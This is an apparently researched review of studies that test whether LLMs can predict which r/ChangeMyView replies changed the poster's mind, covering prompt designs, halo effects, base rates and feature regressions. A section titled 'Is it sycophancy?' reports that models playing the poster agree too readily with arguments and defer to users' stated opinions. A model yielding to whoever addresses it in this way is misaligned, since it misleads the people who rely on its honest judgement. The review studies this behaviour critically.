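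o3 is also the model that the team left out of the three controls. Its 64.5%, the best result in the study, therefore has no comparison with a general analysis or a longer prompt. Another advantage for the technique method is that the team tried several wordings of its prompts and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the validation pairs for each model. They describe no such selection for the simpler prompts.

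The paper concludes that structured guidance about techniques is the main reason for the improvement. The controls support this at least weakly for the averaged scores, but not for the network. Any network trained on deltas can adapt to the forum in ways that an untrained prompt cannot, so a fair test would train the same network on the six general scores, which the team did not do.

They also did not report how well the length of the replies alone predicts the winner. The test for longer prompts concerned the length of the instructions, not the replies. On these same pairs, Tan and colleagues found that word count alone was about 60% accurate for opening replies and 66% for full exchanges. The later paper does not make clear which of the two its models read. If they read opening replies, the simple prompts with the post were about as accurate as a word count, and the best network came close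 to the 2016 classifier's 65.1%. If they read full exchanges, a word count was more accurate than every method in the table.

### Six techniques or one impression

Winning replies had higher average scores than losing ones for all six techniques with every model. The differences were small, between 0.12 and 0.53 points on the ten-point scale, and for o3 they were almost the same for every technique, from 0.46 to 0.51. A good argument avoids five of the six techniques. If the scores measured their use, winning replies would contain more personal attacks, distraction and manipulative language than losing ones, even though the forum forbids rudeness.

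The scoring prompt explains this, because it instructs the model to rate the reply's persuasiveness, defined as its potential to change someone's opinion, and not the strength of the technique. In the bus example, the night-bus reply can get a 6 under "attack on reputation" without attacking anyone, because the model rates it as fairly persuasive overall. The six scores are better understood as six ratings of the reply's overall persuasiveness, each made after the model has reasoned about a different technique.

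Judges often let an overall impression influence ratings that are meant to be separate, which psychologists call the halo effect. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between LLM judges' ratings on most supposedly distinct criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) examined 12 LLM judges on 2,377 student essays and found that scoring each criterion in a separate prompt halved the effect. He found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in LLMs than in trained human raters. Labruna's team used a separate prompt for each technique, but every prompt asked for overall persuasiveness, so this couldn't separate the scores.

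The team's analysis of topics shows the same pattern. For Llama, the gap between winners and losers was larger for all six techniques on one topic (0.40 to 0.61) than on another (0.00 to 0.24). The team takes its analysis as evidence that different techniques work on different subjects, but because all six gaps changed together, the likelier explanation is that the model's overall ratings were better on the first topic.

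To check that the scores were meaningful, the team also applied the method to 536 news articles that people had labelled for the six techniques. They converted each score into a yes or no using the cut-off that worked best on separate articles. The F1, averaged over four models, was 0.722, compared with 0.664 when the team used a single prompt to ask directly which techniques were present.

This is weaker support than it appears. For three of the four models, the best cut-off for manipulative wording was zero, so the method answered yes for every article and was right 91% of the time. For distraction, the same three models had a cut-off above 9, so only a score of 10 counted as a yes. The method therefore answered no for nearly every article and was right about 86% of the time. In these cases, the method was accurate because the cut-offs reflected how common each technique was, and the scores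 hardly mattered. The single prompt had no such adjustment and did not define the techniques.

Different models also gave different scores to the same replies. Agreement between pairs of models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.10 (Llama and o3 on justification) to 0.55 (Gemma and Gemini 1.5 on attacks on reputation). o3 generally gave lower scores than the others and agreed with them least. This disagreement is a reason to train a separate network for each model, as the team did, and to be careful about treating any one model's scores as a description of the reply.

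Accuracy rose slightly with longer scales. With Gemma, the averaged technique scores were 60.6% accurate on a scale from 1 to 5, 60.8% from 1 to 7 and 62.8% from 1 to 10. With o3, the accuracies were 58.9%, 59.1% and 60.1%. Longer scales may capture finer distinctions or just produce fewer ties. All these differences are within the margin of error for a single score.

### Accuracy by topic

The team used a clustering program to sort the discussions into four groups of roughly equal size, which two experts then named. "Food and culture", for instance, includes a post arguing that calzones are better than pizza. Averaged over the five models, the technique method's accuracy was:

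| Topic | Test pairs | Averaged scores | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and culture | 166 | 64.8% | 65.7% |
| Religion and ethical debates | 174 | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Economics and politics | 234 | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| Gender, sexuality and minority rights | 233 | 59.6% | 61.2% |

Labruna and colleagues suggest that persuasion techniques work less well on polarised subjects, where people hold their opinions more firmly. This may be true of the forum as a whole, but it doesn't readily explain these results. Every pair includes a reply that earned a delta, so every OP in the test changed their view, and the judge only has to pick the reply that persuaded them. This could even be easier when the OP is stubborn, if only a clearly better argument would succeed.

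The differences may also be due to chance. A single model's score on one topic has a margin of error of six or seven points, and averaging over models does not reduce it much because they all judged the same pairs. With o3 and the network, the best combination overall, scores ranged only from 64.4% to 66.1% across topics.

### Changed ratings and charitable donations

The team also tested the network version on two datasets where the outcome is a number. In Anthropic's 2024 study, people rated how strongly they agreed with a claim, from 1 to 7, before and after reading an argument for it, and the task was to predict the second rating. Persuasion for Good consists of 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to get another to donate to charity, and the task was to predict the donation in dollars. The team removed the potential donor's side of each conversation so that it could not reveal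 the amount.

They measured errors by root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so a few large mistakes count heavily:

| Method | Agreement ratings (points) | Donations (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, Gemma | 2.09 | 156.05 |
| First prompt, o3 | 1.00 | 148.25 |
| Revised prompt, Gemma | 1.89 | 106.61 |
| Revised prompt, o3 | 0.99 | 97.53 |
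| Technique scores and network | 0.82 | 4.63 |

The network appears much more accurate than the prompted models, especially on donations, but it was trained on 2,757 examples of ratings and 711 of donations, while the prompted models had no training on these tasks. The prompt's wording also contributed to some of the models' errors. The first donation prompt mentioned a range of $0 to $700, and the models guessed far too high; removing the range helped. With the revised prompt, the mean absolute error was about $18 for Gemma and $16 for o3, but a few guesses were still so far off that the RMSE was about $100.

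For the agreement ratings, the network received each reader's first rating as well as the technique scores. As with the debate voters' stances, the first rating alone should be a good predictor. The paper does not report results for predicting no change, or for training the network on the first rating without the technique scores, so its result doesn't show that the techniques helped. It also can't show whether the models had memorised outcomes from the forum, which was one reason for using this newer dataset.

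The simplest comparison for donations is to predict the average amount every time. The team did not include it, but their results show how it would have done. They report $R^2$, which compares a method's squared errors with those from always predicting the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

$y$ is the actual donation, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average donation in the test set. A perfect method scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The network scored −0.19. Its mean squared error was 21.41, so the mean squared error from always predicting the average must be 21.41/1.19, or about 18. That is an RMSE of 4.24 dollars, compared with the network's 4.63.

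## Asking eight models whether the poster would change their mind

Labruna and colleagues always chose between two replies, knowing that one had earned a delta. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues asked eight models to judge each reply separately, answering yes or no to whether it would change the poster's mind. Their 3,016 randomly matched pairs, drawn from 2,262 posts, gave 6,032 judgements for each model. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time and the worst, the older GPT-4o-mini, about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

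The other six were Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5.

### Playing the poster or watching the poster

The first prompt tells the model that it is the OP and gives it the title and text of "its" post. A second message presents the reply as a challenger's answer to that post and asks whether the reply has changed the model's view. The model should award a delta if its claim, as originally stated, no longer fully represents what it believes. For the free-bus post, the prompt would tell the model that it wants free buses, show it the reply that fares pay for the night buses, and ask whether its view has changed.

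The second prompt has the same structure but makes the model an impartial observer. Someone else wants free buses, and the model predicts whether the reply has changed that person's mind.

In both prompts, the model gives its verdict before its justification, so writing the justification can't improve the verdict. Neither prompt includes how often OPs award deltas, so each model applies its own threshold for how persuasive a reply must be. The only information about the OP is the post itself, because the dataset doesn't cover the OP's background or values.

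### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

When the models played the OP, their agreement with the real OPs ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The models differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7 and the larger Qwen mostly missed replies that had earned a delta. Gemini, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Qwen mostly said yes to replies that had not. The table converts the error shares that Chen and colleagues published into separate rates for winning and losing replies:

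| Model and role | Says yes to replies with a delta | Says yes to replies without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the OP | 38% | 27% | 55.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the OP | 57% | 44% | 56.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the OP | 84% | 75% | 54.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% | 53.2% |

MiniMax made both kinds of mistake about equally often, but this may be partly because its answers were inconsistent. Random answers produce both errors in equal numbers, and when the team ran the OP prompt three times, MiniMax gave the same answer each time for only 58.5% of replies. The other seven models were much more consistent.

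These accuracies look poor beside the scores of about 60% that simple prompts achieved on the 2016 pairs, but saying yes or no is harder than choosing between two replies. A rough conversion is possible. Suppose that a model gives every reply an internal rating and says yes above some threshold, and that the ratings of winning and losing replies follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is then

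$$d = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it. The chance that a random winner has a higher rating than a random loser is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ reverses $z$ and turns a point back into a share.

Gemini's rates as the OP give $d = 0.99 - 0.68 = 0.31$, which predicts that it would pick the winner about 59% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the published kappa implies an accuracy of at least 62%. GPT-5.4 Mini provides a check on the conversion because Arnaudo and colleagues gave it both tasks. It said yes to 37.9% of replies with a delta and 30.6% of those without, which predicts 56% accuracy at picking winners, close to its actual 56.9%.

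GPT-5.5 therefore does about as well as the simple prompts that Labruna and colleagues tried, although random pairs should be somewhat easier to judge than pairs with similar vocabulary. Chen and colleagues do not report how well reply length alone would predict their outcomes.

### The role mostly moves the threshold

When Gemini judged as the original poster, it rejected a reply that had changed the poster's view in 8.0% of all judgements and accepted one that had not in 37.6%. When it judged as an observer, these figures were 38.2% and 8.6%. The share of replies it accepted fell from about 80% to about 20%, but its accuracy barely changed. The other seven models also accepted fewer replies as observers, and in that role all eight wrongly rejected replies far more often than they wrongly accepted them.

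Gemini's answers in the two roles matched for 41% of replies, about the highest match possible when it accepts 80% as the OP and 20% as an observer. Nearly every reply it accepted as an observer must therefore be one it also accepted as the OP. The observer prompt made Gemini stricter but gave it little new information about which replies were better.

Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the two that agreed least, GLM-4.7 and Gemini, agreed more with each other than any model did with the OPs. GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third of the replies, and the kappa of 0.190 implies that Gemini accepted about 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 did. The two models therefore disagreed much more about how persuasive a reply had to be than about which replies were persuasive.

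Chen and colleagues infer that LLMs share a way of judging that differs from people's. If so, a vote among several models would probably add little. Rescala and colleagues gained a few points by combining models on the debate data, but their models made quite different mistakes.

However, part of the gap between models and people arises because each delta is one person's noisy reaction, whereas the models' answers are repeatable. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to judge the same replies, so their results don't show whether a human reader would have predicted the OPs' reactions better than the models did.

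Small changes in wording can shift a model's threshold for answering yes even when its role stays the same. Arnaudo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini, as an outsider, whether a reply had changed the writer's view. One version of the prompt removed all signs of the text's source, and the other named r/ChangeMyView and explained the delta. When the forum was named, the model answered yes for between 43% and 46% of winning replies, up from 38%, but it also gave more false yeses, and accuracy stayed at 53.6%.

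That experiment tested whether the model had memorised the outcomes of these old public discussions. If it had, naming the forum should have helped it retrieve them. The estimated effect was −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 2.3), so there was no sign of memorised outcomes. The other models could still have memorised some, but scores this close to chance make much memorisation unlikely.

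Strictness also explains some very low scores on whole discussions. Bhargava and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.25 for Qwen3.6 and 0.13 for gpt-oss when the models saw only the text. Combined with the reported accuracy and AUC, these scores imply that Qwen3.6 answered yes for about 14% of discussions and gpt-oss for about 7%, although more than half contained a delta.

### Is it sycophancy?

Chen and colleagues attribute the effect of the role to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is addressing them. A model playing the OP is the target of the argument and can give in to it, while nobody is addressing a model that plays an observer. They note that people show the reverse pattern, known as the third-person effect, and expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves.

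Other experiments make this explanation plausible. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models deferred more to an opinion introduced by "I believe" than to one introduced by "they believe", by an average of 13.6%. But the first person there referred to the user, whereas here it refers to the role the model plays.

Models also seem to yield too easily when they play people in other settings. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models to repeat an established study of opinions in social networks. The models conformed to those around them more than people did. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK read r/ChangeMyView comments and reported their opinions before and after. Six models then played the same people, starting from each person's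 real opinion. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts.

Sycophancy is still only one possible reason for the shift that Chen and colleagues found, because they changed the task along with the role. As the OP, the model had to evaluate whether its own view had changed, while as an observer it had to predict whether someone else's had. A model making a prediction may draw on the knowledge that people seldom change their minds online. It would then predict fewer changes as an observer even if playing the OP did not make it more agreeable. The team could separate the two explanations by having a model in the OP's role predict its own reaction, or by telling the model in both roles that half the replies had earned a delta.

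Three of the eight models also rejected too many winning replies while playing the OP, and they became even stricter as observers. Sycophancy might explain the increase in strictness, but it did not make these models agreeable when they played the OP.

A model may also give in because it already agreed with the challenger. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that LLM judges rated a bare assertion of something they believed above a well-made argument for the opposite view. Training a model on the beliefs of a fictional character reproduced the bias, which suggests that the beliefs cause it. A model that favours bus fares might therefore play a supporter of free buses badly and concede to almost any objection. If so, the false yeses should cluster on posts whose opinions the model rejects. Chen and colleagues did not measure the models' own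 opinions, so their data cannot yet test this explanation.

### What a yes is worth when deltas are rare

Half the replies in this test had earned a delta, but on the forum very few do. Suppose that the share is 3%, about the rate for human commenters in the University of Zurich's experiment on the forum. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reply earns a delta, given that the judge says yes, is

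$$P(\text{delta} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1-b)},$$

where $b$ is the base rate. Gemini's errors as the OP give a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 75%.

Out of 1,000 replies, 30 would earn a delta, and Gemini would answer yes for about 25 of them. It would also answer yes for about 729 of the other 970. A yes would therefore raise the chance of a delta from 3% to 3.3% (25 of 754). A no would be slightly more informative, lowering it to about 2%.

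As an observer, Gemini would answer yes for about 174 of the same replies, and 7 of those (4.1%) would have a delta. Its accuracy over all 1,000 replies would be about 81%, compared with 27% in the OP's role. But always answering no would be 97% accurate, so the observer's higher accuracy comes almost entirely from answering no more often.

A judge that still accepted 84% of the replies that earned a delta would have to accept only 2.6% of the others for its yes to mean a 50% chance of a delta. GPT-5.5 is the best of the eight models but is nowhere near this. If it said yes to 60% of the balanced set, its kappa would imply that it accepted about 69% of the replies that earned a delta and 51% of those that didn't. A yes would then raise the chance of a delta from 3% to 4%.

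These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test, which they may not. Every post in the test came from an OP who awarded at least one delta, while most OPs on the forum award none. A good reply to a stubborn OP could easily get a false yes, which would make a judge less useful than the figures suggest. But ordinary discussions also contain many brief questions and remarks that a judge could easily reject.

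### Which cues people and models respond to

To find out what the judgements depend on, Chen and colleagues ran two logistic regressions on the same features. One predicted the real deltas and the other predicted the models' answers as the OP, pooled over all eight models. An odds ratio above 1 goes with more deltas, or with more yeses from the models:

| Feature | Real deltas | Models' answers |
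|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses words absent from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words in the reply ("certainly", "nothing") | 1.07 | 1.01, not significant |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03, not significant | 0.90 |
| Lists or bullet points in the reply | 1.06, just short of significant | 1.05 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
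| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99, not significant | 1.16 |

Longer replies and replies with links did better with both posters and models. As in the 2016 data, length and links may only reflect how much the writer knew or how hard they tried. A model could also be responding either to the quality of a long reply or just to its length.

The clearest difference was in new vocabulary. Replies that used words absent from the post earned more deltas, as Tan and colleagues had found in 2016, but the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. In the bus example, a model might favour a reply that repeats "fares", "poor people" and "home" over one that introduces driver shortages or hospital shifts. The OP has probably already thought about the repeated points, but a model playing the OP has only the post to go on and may treat new subjects as a failure to answer it. This could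 explain the difference, but nobody has tested it directly.

A second regression, on 40 finer measures taken largely from the 2016 work, gives less support to the result. None of the measures, including several of shared vocabulary, significantly predicted real deltas after correction for the number of tests. Many of the 40 overlap heavily, which makes it hard to separate their contributions in a regression.

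In both regressions, "we" was associated with less favorable judgments from the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that such language builds rapport with people but makes an argument look softer to a model. The human results don't support the claim about rapport, because "we" had no reliable effect on deltas. The evidence that assertive words affected people and models differently is weak. The effect was significant only for people, but the two estimates, 1.07 and 1.01, are close, and the team doesn't report a test of the difference.

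Formatting should not count as a difference between people and models, because the regression shows nearly identical effects for the two (1.059 for people and 1.052 for models). Only the effect for models was statistically significant, partly because there were more model judgements, and the effect for people narrowly missed the threshold. The abstract says that models, unlike people, favour "surface-level formatting", while the introduction says that models are insensitive to it.

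The last two rows of the table have a deeper problem. Each post appears equally often with a winning and a losing reply, so nothing about the post alone can separate the two groups. The bus post is the same length whichever reply it is paired with. The small effect of post length on real deltas can only be indirect, for example if long posts attract long replies and the regression corrects for reply length. It cannot support Chen and colleagues' interpretation that long posts are harder to argue against.

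The models had no such restriction, because they could say yes to both replies or to neither. Their response to "I" in a post may be sensible. Chen and colleagues list it as a cue that matters only to models, but the matched pairs can't show whether it matters for people too. Tan and colleagues compared different posts and found that OPs who wrote "I" more often were more likely to change their view.

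For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that observers weigh most features more like people do. The largest correction was for post length, where the human figure is close to 1 because of how the team built the pairs. For reply length, which the pairs can measure, the observers' answers moved further from the human result.

Agreement, measured by kappa, was similar for posts that made claims of fact (28.0% of posts), value (44.7%) and policy (27.3%). GPT-5.1 had sorted the posts into these categories. But two team members who sorted 100 posts by hand agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.45), so unreliable categories could be hiding a real difference.

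### Emotion and credibility

The paper finds that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. This finding relies on GPT-5.1's labels for which of the three classical modes of persuasion each reply uses: logos (reason), pathos (emotion) and ethos (credibility, which here includes personal experience and authoritative sources). One reply can use all three.

Almost every reply used logos, so very few show what the other two do by themselves:

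| Modes in the reply | Share of replies | Earned a delta | Models said yes, as the OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos only | 1.0%, about 60 replies | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethos only | 0.2%, about 13 replies | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| All three | 15.2%, about 920 replies | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Of the 60 replies that appealed only to emotion, about 25 earned a delta, while the models predicted one for 15 on average, a gap of 17 points. With so few replies, the share that earned deltas has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The gap is probably not just chance, but it could be due to length. Replies without reasoning or evidence may also be short, the models strongly preferred longer replies, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length.

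The labels are least certain for these rare groups. Two people checked a random sample of 100 replies, which would contain about one purely emotional reply and probably none that relied on credibility alone.

The evidence that the models overweight credibility is weaker. Among the 13 replies that used only ethos, four earned a delta, and the models said yes at almost the same rate. The evidence for overweighting comes from replies that combined modes, such as those using all three, where the models' rate was nine points above the human one. But half of all replies earned a delta by design, while there was no limit on how often the models could say yes. A model that says yes readily will exceed the human rate on many groups even if credibility has no effect on its answers.

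The result also depends on the prompt. When the models were prompted to act as observers, their yes rate for every combination containing logos fell by roughly 24 to 26 points. For replies with all three modes, the rate fell to between 40% and 42%, well below the 57% of such replies that earned a delta. The rate for credibility with emotion also fell below the human rate. Judged by these rates, the same models would appear to undervalue credibility. A fair test would compare replies with and without an appeal to credibility while holding length, the other modes and each model's overall yes rate constant.

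Evidence from live conversations doesn't settle the question either. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people who reported their belief after each message. Among 32 people in the standard condition, more appeals to credibility were associated with less movement towards the persuader's side (p = 0.048), while appeals to reason and emotion had no clear effect. The team found the same pattern for credibility in 750 conversations from an earlier study. This would fit the idea that models overrate credibility, but people have good reason to distrust a chatbot that cites a conversation with a doctor, and they may be more willing to believe a stranger on Reddit who describes working in a hospital.

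### People also disagree about which replies are convincing

The experiment by Pohl and colleagues provides some of the human comparison that deltas lack. Each participant read three comments on each of three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs) and ranked them by how convincing they were. The models playing those participants did the same.

The team compared the rankings by Kendall's coefficient, which for three comments without ties is

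$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{3},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. A coefficient of 1 means identical rankings and 0 is what chance would produce. The averages for the six models lay between −0.036 and 0.020. In other words, a model and the person it was playing ordered a given pair of comments the same way 48% to 51% of the time.

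The participants also disagreed with each other, so this result may be less poor than it looks next to the results on deltas. Many comments came first for some people and last for others, so their average ranks stayed close to the middle. The models ranked the same comments high or low whichever person they were playing. No fixed ranking could match many of these readers, and Pohl and colleagues do not report how well one person's ranking predicted another's. A coefficient near zero might therefore be close to the best achievable.

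When the team removed demographic information, personality traits or both from the reader descriptions given to three of the models, the models' simulated opinions did not become consistently less accurate. The reader's earlier opinion mattered much more. A post on r/ChangeMyView already states the OP's opinion, so adding the OP's age or education to the prompt may not improve a model's judgements much.

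### Which models researchers have tested

GPT-5.5 is the most capable model with published results on deltas. The two later studies, both from October 2026, used smaller models. Arnaudo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini, and Bhargava and colleagues used Qwen3.6 27B and gpt-oss 20B. Pohl and colleagues included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but they measured changes of opinion among recruited readers, not deltas.

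In their comparison of evaluation methods, Dementaviciute and colleagues rate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are themselves. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which either model, or a newer one, judges which replies earned a delta.

Newer models may do better. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa of the eight and GPT-4o-mini, one of the oldest, had the lowest. But GPT-5.5 was only five percentage points more accurate, a small gain given how much more capable it is in general.

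## Having a model describe replies and a classifier weigh the descriptions

A prompted judge has to recognise what a reply does, such as giving an example or granting the OP a point, and also estimate how much that matters to OPs. In a hybrid, the LLM only rates each reply on a list of qualities, and a classifier learns from past deltas how much weight to give each quality. Labruna and colleagues built a hybrid by training a network on their technique scores, but all six scores were really ratings of overall persuasiveness. Other researchers have asked for ratings of separate qualities, hoping to learn which ones are associated with a change of view.

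Suppose an LLM rates two replies to the free-bus post from 0 to 10. The night-bus reply gets 8 for concrete examples and 1 for combative tone, and the reply that calls free buses a bribe gets 4 and 7. A logistic regression multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{first reply won}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \sum_k w_k\,(r_{1k} - r_{2k})$$

$r_{1k}$ and $r_{2k}$ are the ratings of the two replies on quality $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that quality. With invented weights of 0.1 for examples and −0.05 for combative tone, $u$ is 0.1 × 4 + (−0.05) × (−6) = 0.7, which gives the night-bus reply a 67% chance of being the winner. In a real hybrid, the classifier learns the weights from the deltas, so nobody has to decide in advance what persuades people.

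### Finding the qualities to rate

Somebody still has to choose the list. Arnaudo and colleagues had LLMs draw it up from the discussions themselves:

1. The team took 300 replies from the 2016 training data, each with its post. GPT-5.4 Mini compared them two at a time, 6,000 comparisons in all, so that each reply took part in 40. The two replies always answered different posts. For each comparison, the model listed the differences that might affect whether the OP's view changed, and said which side showed more of each quality. The prompt told it to ignore the topic, its own opinion and "length in itself".
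2. The model named seven or eight differences per comparison, in 17,724 different wordings. The larger GPT-5.4 sorted the wordings that had come up at least ten times into 45 groups. The team dropped the groups that described the post, which both replies in a matched pair share, and two leftover groups. That left 29 qualities of the reply.
3. A statistical model estimated how much of each quality each of the 300 replies had, and the team used it to discard qualities that the comparisons could not measure reliably.

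For any one quality, the statistical model gives the probability that the LLM will name the first reply as having more of it:

$$P(\text{first named}) = \sigma\big(f(\Delta) + \gamma\big) \times \sigma(\Delta + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\Delta$ is the true difference between the two replies in the quality being compared. The first factor is the chance that the LLM mentions the quality. It rises with the size of the difference, whichever reply has more, because $f(\Delta) = \ln(e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta})$ increases with $|\Delta|$. $\gamma$ is the LLM's general tendency to mention that quality. The second factor is the chance that the LLM then names the first reply, and $\beta$ corrects for position bias.

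With $\gamma$ at −2 and no position bias, the LLM mentions "concrete examples" in about 21% of comparisons between replies that have equally many, and names each reply in half of those. If the first reply is ahead by 2, the LLM mentions examples in 50% of comparisons and names the first reply in 88% of those, or 44% of all comparisons. So when the LLM doesn't mention examples, that suggests the two replies hardly differ in them. A program searches for the scores that make the LLM's 6,000 answers most probable.

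The team kept a quality only if at least three quarters of the spread in its scores reflected real differences rather than noise, and the comparisons gave precise enough scores. Sixteen of the 29 qualities passed.

To check the method, the team also ran it on 200 artificial job applications in which they had planted 16 relevant qualities, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16 at a cost of $3.45. GPT-5.4 found 13 for $0.26 when it read all the applications at once. The forum replies have no planted qualities, so the only check there is whether the qualities the method finds predict deltas.

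### Accuracy on 800 pairs

GPT-5.4 Mini next rated the replies in 400 training pairs and 800 held-out pairs. It saw one reply at a time, with its post, and scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each quality. It rated each reply twice, with the qualities in a different order each time, and the team averaged the two sets of ratings. A logistic regression learned its weights from the 400 training pairs. The held-out pairs are the 2016 test set minus seven pairs in which a reply had fewer than 20 words or more than 1,200.

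| Method | Training pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 3,411 | 64.9% | 61.5–68.0% |
| The 2016 features | 400 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |
| 29 discovered qualities | 400 | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| The 16 reliable ones | 400 | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| Embeddings | 400 | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0% |
| 16 qualities GPT-5.4 listed without seeing data | 400 | 61.3% | 58.0–64.6% |
| 42 qualities GPT-5.4 listed after reading 752 pairs | 400 | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3% |
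| Word count alone | 400 | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.4 Mini which reply won | none | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9% |

(Embeddings are lists of numbers, here 3,072 of them, that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. They can predict well, but nobody can read off what any one number stands for.)

The interval for direct judging overlaps all the others except those for the 2016 features and for embeddings trained on all the pairs, but it overlaps the interval for the 29 discovered qualities by only half a point. The other intervals in the table all overlap one another, so the ranking between word count and the best embeddings is uncertain.

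The methods could still differ in accuracy even though their intervals overlap, because they were all tested on the same pairs. Predictions based on the 29 qualities were correct on 27 more pairs than predictions based on word count. By McNemar's test, that lead would be significant at the 5% level if the two methods gave different answers on fewer than about 190 pairs. The paper does not report how many pairs they differed on.

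Most of the gain over direct judging came from the 16 qualities that GPT-5.4 listed in advance, knowing only that people state views online and others try to change them. Using these qualities raised accuracy from 56.9% to 61.3%, and the discovered list got 11 more pairs right. GPT-5.4 Mini's ratings evidently contain information about the outcome that its own verdicts do not use, and a regression trained on 400 examples can extract some of it.

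The 62.6% score came from the plain 0-to-10 ratings of all 29 qualities, without the statistical model. That model only filtered the qualities, which removed almost half of them and reduced the number of correctly judged pairs by four. In another version, GPT-5.4 Mini compared each held-out reply with 16 training replies instead of giving it a number. That version took more than six times as many prompts and scored slightly lower, at 61.4%.

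The discovered qualities have one clear advantage in that they overlap less than those on the list written in advance. Arnaudo and colleagues measured this by the number of independent directions in which a set of ratings varies. With 16 ratings, the number would be 1 if they always rose and fell together and 16 if they were unrelated. It was about 4 for the list written in advance and between 6 and 7 for the discovered qualities. The halo effect that made the six technique scores nearly interchangeable is weaker here but still substantial.

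### Which qualities go with deltas

For each quality, the team counted how often the winning reply had the higher rating. A quality unrelated to deltas would give 50%.

| Quality of the reply | Winner rated higher |
|---|---|
| Concrete examples | 60.4% |
| Qualified claims, with exceptions or a narrower scope | 59.6% |
| An organised rebuttal in several steps | 58.3% |
| Counterexamples | 58.1% |
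| Outside evidence, such as citations or expert authority | 57.5% |
| Analogies | 57.0% |
| Direct answers to the OP's specific points | 55.4% |
| Granting part of the OP's point first | 53.2%, not significant |
| Emotional appeal and empathy | 51.6%, not significant |
| Appeals to moral principle or rights | 50.1%, not significant |
| Personal experience | 49.7%, not significant |
| Combative tone | 48.5%, not significant |

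Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. After a correction for the number of tests, 19 of the 29 qualities differed significantly, and the winner had more of each of those 19.

The result for combative tone is in the expected direction, but the forum's rule against rudeness may leave too few hostile replies to show an effect. Personal experience made no difference, whereas *ARGUS* found that comments with higher story scores earned more deltas. These measures differ because a story can be about somebody else. The matched pairs also compare replies to the same post, while the *ARGUS* regression controlled for the post only roughly.

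Evidence has the most support from other studies. Replies with links did better in the 2016 data, even when both replies were equally long. They also did better in the regression by Chen and colleagues, which adjusted for length. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found a clear positive association between evidence and persuasion in *Persuasion Index*, which uses word lists and fixed rules to measure 55 features of a text. An LLM helped write the word lists but did not rate any replies. On single replies from the 2016 pairs, a regression on the 55 features was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 52.8% for zero-shot GPT-4o. The features include length, which may account for part of that lead.

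The hybrid by Freeborn and colleagues, which weighs an LLM's yes-or-no labels for ten strategies, gave nearly the opposite result. Conceding and compromising had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), followed by empathy and rapport (0.39). The coefficient for logical reasoning and evidence was small and negative (−0.16, p = 0.029).

Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. Their outcome was whether a discussion cut off midway would eventually produce a delta, which might go to a different reply. Their yes-or-no labels also don't distinguish careful use of evidence from passing use, and their category combines evidence with logical reasoning, which was the most common strategy. Their regression lets each strategy's effect vary with the LLM's own forecast for the discussion, so a single coefficient does not give the strategy's overall effect. The matched pairs are a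 better test of which of two replies to the same OP will win, and in those pairs concession had at most a weak effect. Musi and colleagues also found concessions almost equally common in winning and losing replies.

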